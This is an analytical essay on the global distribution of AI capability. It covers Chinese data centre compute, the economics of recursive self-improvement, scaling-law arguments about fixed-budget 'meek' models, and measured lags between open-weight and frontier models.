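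China's largest data centres are much smaller than Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

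Colossus 2 had grown to about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 percent. A larger Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has about 108,000 H100-equivalents and may have 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Chip production limits how fast China can catch up. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so Huawei's output alone understates the computing power they have.

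Even 7 percent of the largest data centre is a great deal of compute. If Horinger ran at full capacity for 90 days, it would supply about 175 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $350 million, in the same range as the most expensive training run in Poleg's chart. Huawei's chips may achieve lower utilisation, and the leaders may have trained larger models without disclosing the cost. Still, China can probably find enough chips for a very large final run, but it is harder to find enough to also run all the experiments that come before it and serve millions of customers at the same time.

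### Would AI that speeds up research widen the lead?

The leaders could pull away from everyone else if their models helped them build better models. This has begun to happen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They think AI could automate all AI research within a few years and that progress could then accelerate dramatically. Some of them are senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

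Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether better AI makes further improvements easier faster than the remaining problems get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this with elasticities, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. With the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress in algorithms speeds up by itself if

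e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, e₂ the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and e₃ the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. Suppose e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.7 and e₃ is 0.6. Then e₁ + e₂e₃ is 0.82, so growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and e₂ rises to 1.1, the sum is 1.06 and growth accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on a common index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents came into use, though it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about what would follow full automation, citing estimates that imply a tenfold increase in the pace of progress within about a year and a half if no other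 bottleneck appears.

Even a large acceleration would not necessarily increase the frontier lag, the number of months by which a follower trails. If a leader is six months ahead and then works at ten times its old pace for six months, while the follower's pace stays the same, the leader ends up five years ahead, measured at the old pace. But if the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, it still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. In the meantime the gap could be enormous, which is why Chan and colleagues worry that a modest military lead could become decisive.

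The lag would grow if the leader could accelerate more than the follower, and compute might allow that. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once both use AI to do it. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, because many experiments cannot run in parallel. If the advantage lasted a year, the leader would make almost as much progress in that year as the follower would in two.

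The chance of an explosion and the advantage of having more chips both depend on whether experiments need more compute as models grow. If they do, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion, but developers with the most chips would keep an advantage. If small experiments are enough, an explosion is more likely, and a follower with far fewer chips might also be able to start one.

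The record so far better supports the view that countries behind the frontier can catch up. The United States has had far more compute than China for years, yet Brookings describes the best Chinese models as several months or more behind. Distillation has probably helped. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. Parrack thinks that distillation or theft could erase an American lead almost overnight.

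However, most of this record comes from before AI did much of the research. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and competitors cannot distil a model until they can query it. I therefore expect AI-assisted research to widen the lead most if the leaders keep their best models to themselves for a long time, but they would then give up some of the revenue they need to pay for compute.

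### What cheap electricity can buy

Countries without a frontier developer may still hope to host data centres. Those with cheap electricity seem to have an advantage, because data centres can serve customers anywhere in the world. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) tested this for the World Bank with a trade model covering 85 countries. In the model, buyers compare the cost of producing compute in each country, adjusted for network delays and for how much they trust the country with their data.

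Hardware makes up about 90 percent of production costs and its price is about the same everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent. Suppose one country can supply an hour of chip time for $1.70 and another for $2.00. If buyers mentally add 20 percent to the cheaper country's price because they doubt its courts or data protection, its effective price is $2.04 and it loses the sale.

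Financing can have a similar effect. If a local company pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, each chip-hour costs it another $0.29. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

The pattern of investment seems to fit Lokshin's explanation. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most investment among developing economies, though their costs are about average. This is only modest support, since India and Brazil also have large home markets that would attract data centres whatever foreign buyers thought of their institutions.

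Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that electricity prices are secondary, but they give more weight to speed. In their financial model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is worse than paying double for electricity. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, mainly because large projects move fastest there, and Germany ranks last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. On this view, a government could do more by speeding up permits and grid connections than by subsidising power.

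Some countries have attracted large projects. Armenia is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment, and Google has committed $15 billion to India. But hosting a data centre does not make a country able to produce frontier AI. The owner decides which models run there and can keep the training methods at home. The host country gets tax revenue and some jobs. It also has more leverage than a country that only buys access to models hosted elsewhere, because it could threaten to cut off the electricity in a dispute.

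### Cheaper compute, subsidies and split training runs

The cost of entry may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because compute keeps getting cheaper and developers keep finding ways to use less of it. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 each year, not counting improvements in chips.

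Cheaper compute makes it much easier to match an old model, but the leaders use their savings to train something better. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending keeps rising because usage grows faster than unit costs fall. In the entry model, the fixed cost of producing last year's model drops, but so does the amount customers will pay for it. Cheaper compute will probably let more countries make a useful model without adding many to the frontier. The usefulness of these cheaper models depends partly on whether the gains from additional training shrink.

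Governments could also pay the fixed cost, as they did for Airbus. Suppose again that S is 100 and F is 11, so that the market supports two companies. If a government supports a third, each will earn 6.25 before the fixed cost, and the government will have to give its own company at least 4.75 a year. The two existing companies will make losses as well. If one gives up, there will be two producers again, though one of them will be in a new country. A subsidy may therefore change where frontier models come from without increasing the number of companies that make them.

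The cost of producing frontier AI would deter most governments. Brookings compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to invest in one year. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that even for a single data centre, subsidies have to be very large to make much difference, because the hardware costs so much. But a government content with a developer the size of Z.ai could cover all of that developer's R&D compute for about $216 million a year, which dozens of countries could afford.

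Several countries could also split a training run between their data centres. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text. The sites then combine their changes to the parameters so that the copies stay identical.

The difficulty is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the sites exchange data after every training step and a step takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than half their time waiting. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site takes several hundred steps before it shares its changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the wait in this example falls to about 0.3 percent of the total time. But the copies of the model diverge more when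 they train separately for longer, which can make the training less effective.

Splitting a training run across sites helps where no single site has enough electricity, and it might allow European countries to train a model together that none of them could train alone. But it does not reduce the number of operations, so the participants together still need as many chips as a single site would. Ten sites like Horinger would together have about 810,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half as many as Colossus 2. Equipping them would take about 1.05 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

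## What scaling laws predict about small budgets

Most countries and companies cannot pay for frontier training, but many could train a cheaper model. How far that model lags behind depends on how much the leaders' extra spending improves theirs. Developers with small budgets would keep falling further behind if every tenfold increase in spending brought the same improvement, but they might come close to the leaders without ever matching their spending if each increase brings a smaller improvement than the last.

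Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the improvements shrink fast enough for the gap to close. Their "meek" model is the best one a developer can train on a budget that stays fixed over time, which is $1,000 in their main example.

### How error falls with compute

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources that went into training it. Gundlach and colleagues use

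L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here C is *effective compute*, the training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token in a text. The error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.1, the error is 2.3. L0 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the *reducible error*.

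The exponent α determines how quickly returns diminish. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 0.155, following measurements that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. At that value, halving the reducible error takes about 88 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)). Halving it again takes another factor of 88, so the second halving takes far more compute than the first and removes half as much error.

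### A $1,000 model against the frontier

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. With A = 1,070 and L0 = 1.7, each developer's model has an error of 2.55, of which 0.85 is reducible.

Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit, so the effective compute of the fixed-budget model grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The frontier developer also raises its spending by a factor of 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows about fourteenfold. After t years the gap between the two models' errors is

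gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)) ≈ 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

In other words, the fixed-budget model loses 19 percent of its remaining reducible error each year and the frontier model loses 34 percent. At first the frontier model improves more and the gap widens. After a few years it has so little reducible error left that 34 percent of it is less than 19 percent of what the other model has left, and the gap starts to narrow. The turning point comes at

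t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Frontier budget | Error of fixed-budget model | Error of frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray puts the peak at roughly five years, but the formula gives 3.3 years with the published values.

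Year 0 is when the fixed budget could still pay for a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000 that was 2017, so year 10 is 2027, and $336 million is reasonable for a very large training run around then. The year-20 budget of $113 trillion is unrealistic, since it roughly equals the world's annual economic output. But if the frontier developer stopped raising its budget after year 10, the year-20 gap would only fall from 0.012 to 0.011, because by then extra spending has almost no effect on this measure.

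It is hard to say what a gap of 0.01 would mean to a user. At the peak, the frontier model gives the correct next token about 22 percent more probability, on a geometric average, than the fixed-budget model. By year 20 the difference is about 1 percent. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to determine, with a 5 percent chance of error, which model predicts it better. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. So even in year 20, one long paragraph would be enough to tell the models apart, at least for an observer who could see their probabilities.

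### A smaller exponent and a longer wait

The timing depends heavily on α. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a much smaller exponent, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 0.057. Later researchers traced much of the difference to the small size of Kaplan's models and to how his team counted parameters and ran the training. But 0.155 may be too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found using the same way of splitting text into tokens.

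| Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Year in which the gap peaks | Gap in year 20 (starting reducible error = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 88 times | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.093 | 1,700 times | 5.6 | 7 |
| 0.057 | 190,000 times | 9.1 | 16 |

The peak gap is 24 percent of the starting reducible error in all three cases. A smaller exponent only stretches the same curve over more years. With the oldest exponent, the gap peaks after nearly a decade, and the fixed-budget developer takes until about year 54 to reach the position it would otherwise reach in year 20.

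The frontier lag grows while the gap in error shrinks, for every value of α. In year t, the fixed-budget model has as much effective compute as the frontier model had in year 0.52t, so it reaches the frontier's year-5 level 4.7 years late and its year-10 level 9.3 years late. A small developer that stays a constant number of months behind, as some appear to, must therefore be spending more each year or drawing on the leaders' methods and models.

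### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most users don't need to train anything, and Gundlach and colleagues' model predicts much faster convergence for them. For a user who can pay one cent per million tokens, they assume that the size of model the user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of falling prices.

A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the compute for training it well grows with the square of its size. A ninefold increase in size takes 81 times the training compute. Better training methods add a further factor of 2.8, so the effective compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, against fourteenfold at the frontier. A user who at first can afford only a model a hundredth the size of the largest one catches up in 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation counts some of the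 improvement twice. Without the extra factor of 2.8 for the user's model, catching up takes a little over five years.

The gap is then zero, because the user is running the frontier model itself. But this requires a developer to publish the model or host it at a price close to the cost of running it. The result would hold even if only one company in the world could train such models, because it concerns only their use. It also assumes that a job takes a fixed number of tokens. Models that reason at length before answering may use many times more, so a user who pays less per token can still pay more for a finished letter or program.

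### Bounded and unbounded measures

Error on text cannot fall below L0, so any two models that keep improving will end up close together on this measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models also converge on other measures. The group includes all three researchers who wrote the original paper, and its findings, presented in July 2026, substantially narrow the original claim.

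A measure here is a function P(C) that never falls as effective compute C rises. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One developer's compute grows as a^t and a richer developer's as b^t, where b > a > 1. A measure is "meek" if the difference P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) shrinks to zero over time for every such a and b, and "mighty" if it does not.

Every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the difference between the two developers' scores goes to zero. This is because both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards M, the lowest ceiling on the score.

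An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (strictly, if P(C)/log log C goes to zero, given reasonably regular growth). To see why, compare what happens to three measures under the growth rates in the worked example:

- If P = C^k for some positive k, as in a power law, the gap grows exponentially.
- If P = ln C, the gap grows by ln 3.57, or about 1.27, every year.
- If P = ln ln C, the gap approaches a constant. The logarithm of the frontier's compute grows 1.93 times as fast as the logarithm of the other developer's, so the gap settles at ln 1.93, or about 0.66.

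A measure that grows like log log C rises extremely slowly, gaining the same amount each time compute is squared. Few people would pay for more compute to get so little, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also show that the dividing line stays in the same place if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, so the result does not depend on today's growth rates continuing.

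### The same models on two scales

The same skill can be measured by accuracy, which has a ceiling of 100 percent, or by the length of task a model can complete, which has no ceiling. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with independent probability ε. It completes all n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails on 1 percent of steps, and about 693 for one that fails on 0.1 percent. The models' accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long.

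METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length in a similar way. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Fogelson and colleagues used this trend to compare the frontier with a developer whose budget stays at GPT-4's level (released in March 2023). In their illustration, the fixed-budget developer moves along the trend at 55 percent of the frontier's speed. The table applies their published formulas.

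| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The fixed-budget model is much worse than the frontier model at one-hour tasks in the fifth year, but nearly as good in the tenth. In the tenth year it is still useless for a project that would take one person seven years, which the frontier model has an even chance of completing.

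These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the long horizons are especially uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own researchers write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

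A tenfold lead in task length may represent a small advantage in one range and a large one in another, because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

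Reliability can also be measured on two scales, percentage points and nines. A model whose letters are 99 percent correct is only 0.9 percentage points behind a rival at 99.9 percent, but a hospital that sends 30,000 letters a year would get 300 faulty letters from the first and 30 from the second. Engineers call this tenfold cut in errors an extra nine. By the scaling law with α = 0.155, and if the error rate falls in proportion to reducible error, each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rates in the worked example, a frontier developer gains a nine in under six years and a developer on a fixed budget in about eleven, so the fixed-budget developer falls further behind in nines even as its accuracy approaches 100 percent.

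### Good enough, or better than a rival's

Diffusion therefore depends largely on what people use a capability for. A hospital wants letters that are correct and readable. Once a cheap model writes them well enough, the hospital isn't harmed if others have a better one, and if a doctor checks every letter anyway, an increase in reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% may be worth little. Capability of this kind should spread to small developers, and through them to users who want to have their own copy of a model as well as use it.

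This has already happened in chess. Beating the world champion once took a specially built computer, and now a cheap phone can do it. Suppose a phone is a thousand times as strong as the champion, meaning it wins a thousand games for each one it loses, and the best engine is a million times as strong as the champion. Against the champion, the phone would win 99.9 percent of its games and the engine practically all of them, so either is good enough for beating people. But the engine would also win 99.9 percent of its games against the phone.

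Many uses of AI involve an opponent or a competitor. A bank defending its network must be better than its attackers, and a trading firm must be faster or more accurate than other traders. If a buyer awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, even a tiny lead wins every time. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their framework cannot describe such cases directly, because the reward depends on several players' scores at once, and that the frontier developer may keep winning even on a bounded measure. When the prize goes to whoever finishes first, as with a patent, the time lag matters more than the gap in score, and a fixed budget makes that lag longer every year.

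Even if both sides had identical models, the richer side would have an advantage because it could run more copies. A company with a million copies can check more software for weaknesses or test more drug candidates than a company with a thousand. Fogelson and colleagues leave this economic question to later work. The number of copies each side can run may matter more than the quality of the models, since it depends on who has the chips.

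The spread of "good enough" capability can be dangerous. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger, so the threshold matters most. Small developers will eventually reach any fixed threshold if shared progress continues. Keeping chips from them would delay this but not prevent it. At the growth rates in the original paper, if the frontier reaches a level in year 5, a developer with a fixed budget reaches it 4.7 years later. That gap would be the time available to prepare.

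A ceiling on usefulness would also limit the leaders' spending, because they can only keep raising their budgets if customers pay for the improvements. If most customers are satisfied with a fixed level of capability, revenue will stop growing fast enough to justify larger budgets, and the gap in compute may stop widening.

### Does everyone share the progress?

In this theory, the models that a fixed budget can train improve only because chips, algorithms and data improve for everybody. The assumed rate of improvement is high. Yearly gains of 1.4 times from chips and 2.8 times from algorithms should together have cut the cost of matching an old model about 14,000-fold in seven years. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spent about $73 to match GPT-2, a model that had cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. That is a 600-fold reduction, or 2.5 times a year, whereas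 the assumed rate would have brought the cost down to $3.

Small developers may also gain less from the same discoveries. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that trained small models on each combination of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer recipes and data together made training only 1.57 times as efficient each year. If the $1,000 developer improved at that rate while the frontier continued at 2.8, the gap would peak at 0.36 instead of 0.20, and would still be 0.24 in year 10 and 0.07 in year 20.

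Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments gave an exponent of 0.093, offer a possible reason. They removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. The big exception was replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target got harder, and they extrapolate an advantage of several hundredfold at the scale of 2023 models. On this evidence, most of the measured progress in algorithms went to developers who could afford large training runs. But the older design was tested only at very small scales, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

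Leaders also keep some discoveries to themselves. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher behind one widely used estimate admits that it made the "clearly false" assumption that all companies' methods were equally good. Published estimates of yearly progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so the 2.8 in the worked example is one plausible value among many. Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded measures still converge as long as some shared progress continues, however slow. That is correct, but convergence that took fifty years would be of little use to a country planning for the next ten.

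The theory leaves out distillation, which helps small developers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. A developer that can learn from frontier models this way gets part of the benefit of the leaders' spending, so its effective compute grows faster than its budget suggests.

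### When models learn from more than a fixed body of text

The scaling law also assumes that both models learn to predict the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues say models converge because human text requires a limited range of abilities, and models master rarer and rarer ones as they improve. But a model can gain an important ability while its average error barely falls. If one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and a model that cannot do arithmetic has an error of 5 on those tokens, learning it perfectly lowers the average error by only 0.0005.

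In the podcast's experiment, better training data improved efficiency twelvefold over six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The newer collections were mostly careful selections from the same public web pages, and developers can repeat that selection only so many times. After that, developers who can pay experts to write new material or can generate good synthetic data may have an advantage, though the experiment tested neither approach. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

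Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory. A model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model can therefore learn skills that are rare or absent in human writing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes reports that leading companies were disappointed with their largest runs on text and were turning to reasoning models instead. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its flagship models for 18 months on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got its gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. A formula for how well a model predicts text does not capture those gains.

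The theorem about bounded measures still holds, because it makes no assumption about how a model learns. A model's success rate on a fixed set of programming tasks cannot exceed 100 percent. But the numbers in the worked example become much less relevant, because nobody has shown that skills learned through reinforcement learning improve with an exponent of 0.155 or approach a similar floor. In competitive games, a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might widen its lead over its opponent indefinitely, though Gundlach and colleagues note that returns may diminish again close to perfect play. Writing software and doing research have no obvious equivalent of perfect play.

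Larger budgets may also favour reinforcement learning. In experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to spend on it rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those are tiny models, and the trend may not continue. If it does, the leaders will put a growing share of their money into the training for which the case for convergence is weakest. They will also need tasks to train on, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. When a competitor pays for environments and keeps them private, a small developer cannot download them the way it can download a free public collection of web pages.

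## How far cheaper and open models trail the frontier

Released models can help check the theory. Their release dates and test scores are public, and researchers can estimate, with varying confidence, how much compute went into each one. The scores also reflect things a scaling law leaves out, such as practice environments and learning from stronger models.

### Why compute matters most at the top

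In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) assembled these figures for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

They then used a regression to split each model's score into four parts. The effect of compute comes from comparing models that the same developer released in the same period with different amounts of training. Comparing periods, with compute and developer held equal, gives the progress that all developers shared. Comparing developers, with compute and period held equal, gives what the paper's title calls "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. Whatever remains belongs to the individual model. The equation is

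ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where s is the corrected share of right answers. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, which would lift a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The table applies this to two changes over the period. The best model's score rose from 30 percent (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85 percent (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15 percent got smaller, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

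| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress was worth the same 0.7 in both cases, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. At the frontier this added relatively little, because developers also raised compute nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. At the 15 percent level, developers used the same kind of progress to save compute. The compute needed for the smallest adequate model fell about 50-fold, or close to 8,000-fold if small developers are included. A follower can therefore reach an old score at a falling cost and still be unable to afford the newest one.

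The share attributed to compute is less certain than it appears. When Mertens and colleagues limited the regression to the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, the extra compute behind GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, though compute remains the main driver when Mertens and colleagues exclude such estimates.

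The 50-fold fall in compute appears to count only what Nvidia needed to make Minitron 4B once it already had a larger model. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters and trained what was left on the larger model's outputs, using about 94 billion tokens. The study's compute figure for Minitron matches the compute for that last step alone. Training the larger model had taken about 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly six times as many as training Flan-UL2.

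The percentages from Mertens and colleagues describe an earlier generation of models, because their data end in March 2025 and they left out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier.

### Turning scores into months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in log-odds, but it requires a single scale for models that took different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows a method from school examinations. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

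1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests in a broadly similar way.

Once every model has a score, researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by looking back to when the best closed model was at that level. They can count from the release of the frontier model with the closest score or from when the frontier first moved past the open model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had raised the frontier to 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi was therefore eight months behind by the first method and five months behind by the second.

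Epoch AI counts from the later date. It allows for noise by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. By this rule, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If the open model's own score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months.

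In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three and a half months since January 2023, usually rounded to three, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well inside that range, so the two figures are poor evidence that open models were falling further behind. The lag also varies with each release. For a while in 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

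The frontier's lead, measured as the difference in scores on the same day, averaged eight points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By 1 September it was five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Some observers expected the lag to vanish. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on another popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he did not take that date very seriously because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

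### Public tests and private ones

Chinese developers look closer to the frontier on tests they choose themselves. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. On tests CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them not public, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In its technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months.

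The eight-month lag meant a large difference in ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, released the day before it, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI found a shorter lag, about six months, for the next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. But the size of the gap depended on the test, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

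Z.ai's tuning of its model to the public tests probably explains part of the difference, since Epoch AI also finds that open models do relatively worse on private tests. But PortBench is also harder than the mathematics problems, which are now too easy to separate good models. GLM-5.2 also trailed on CTF-Archive, a difficult set of hacking challenges, even though anyone can download it. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent there and GPT-5.5 scored 70. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored only 61 percent on PortBench, so a low score on that test does not prove tuning.

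Governments have studied this lag most closely in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. It warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the big jump closed models made in April 2026.

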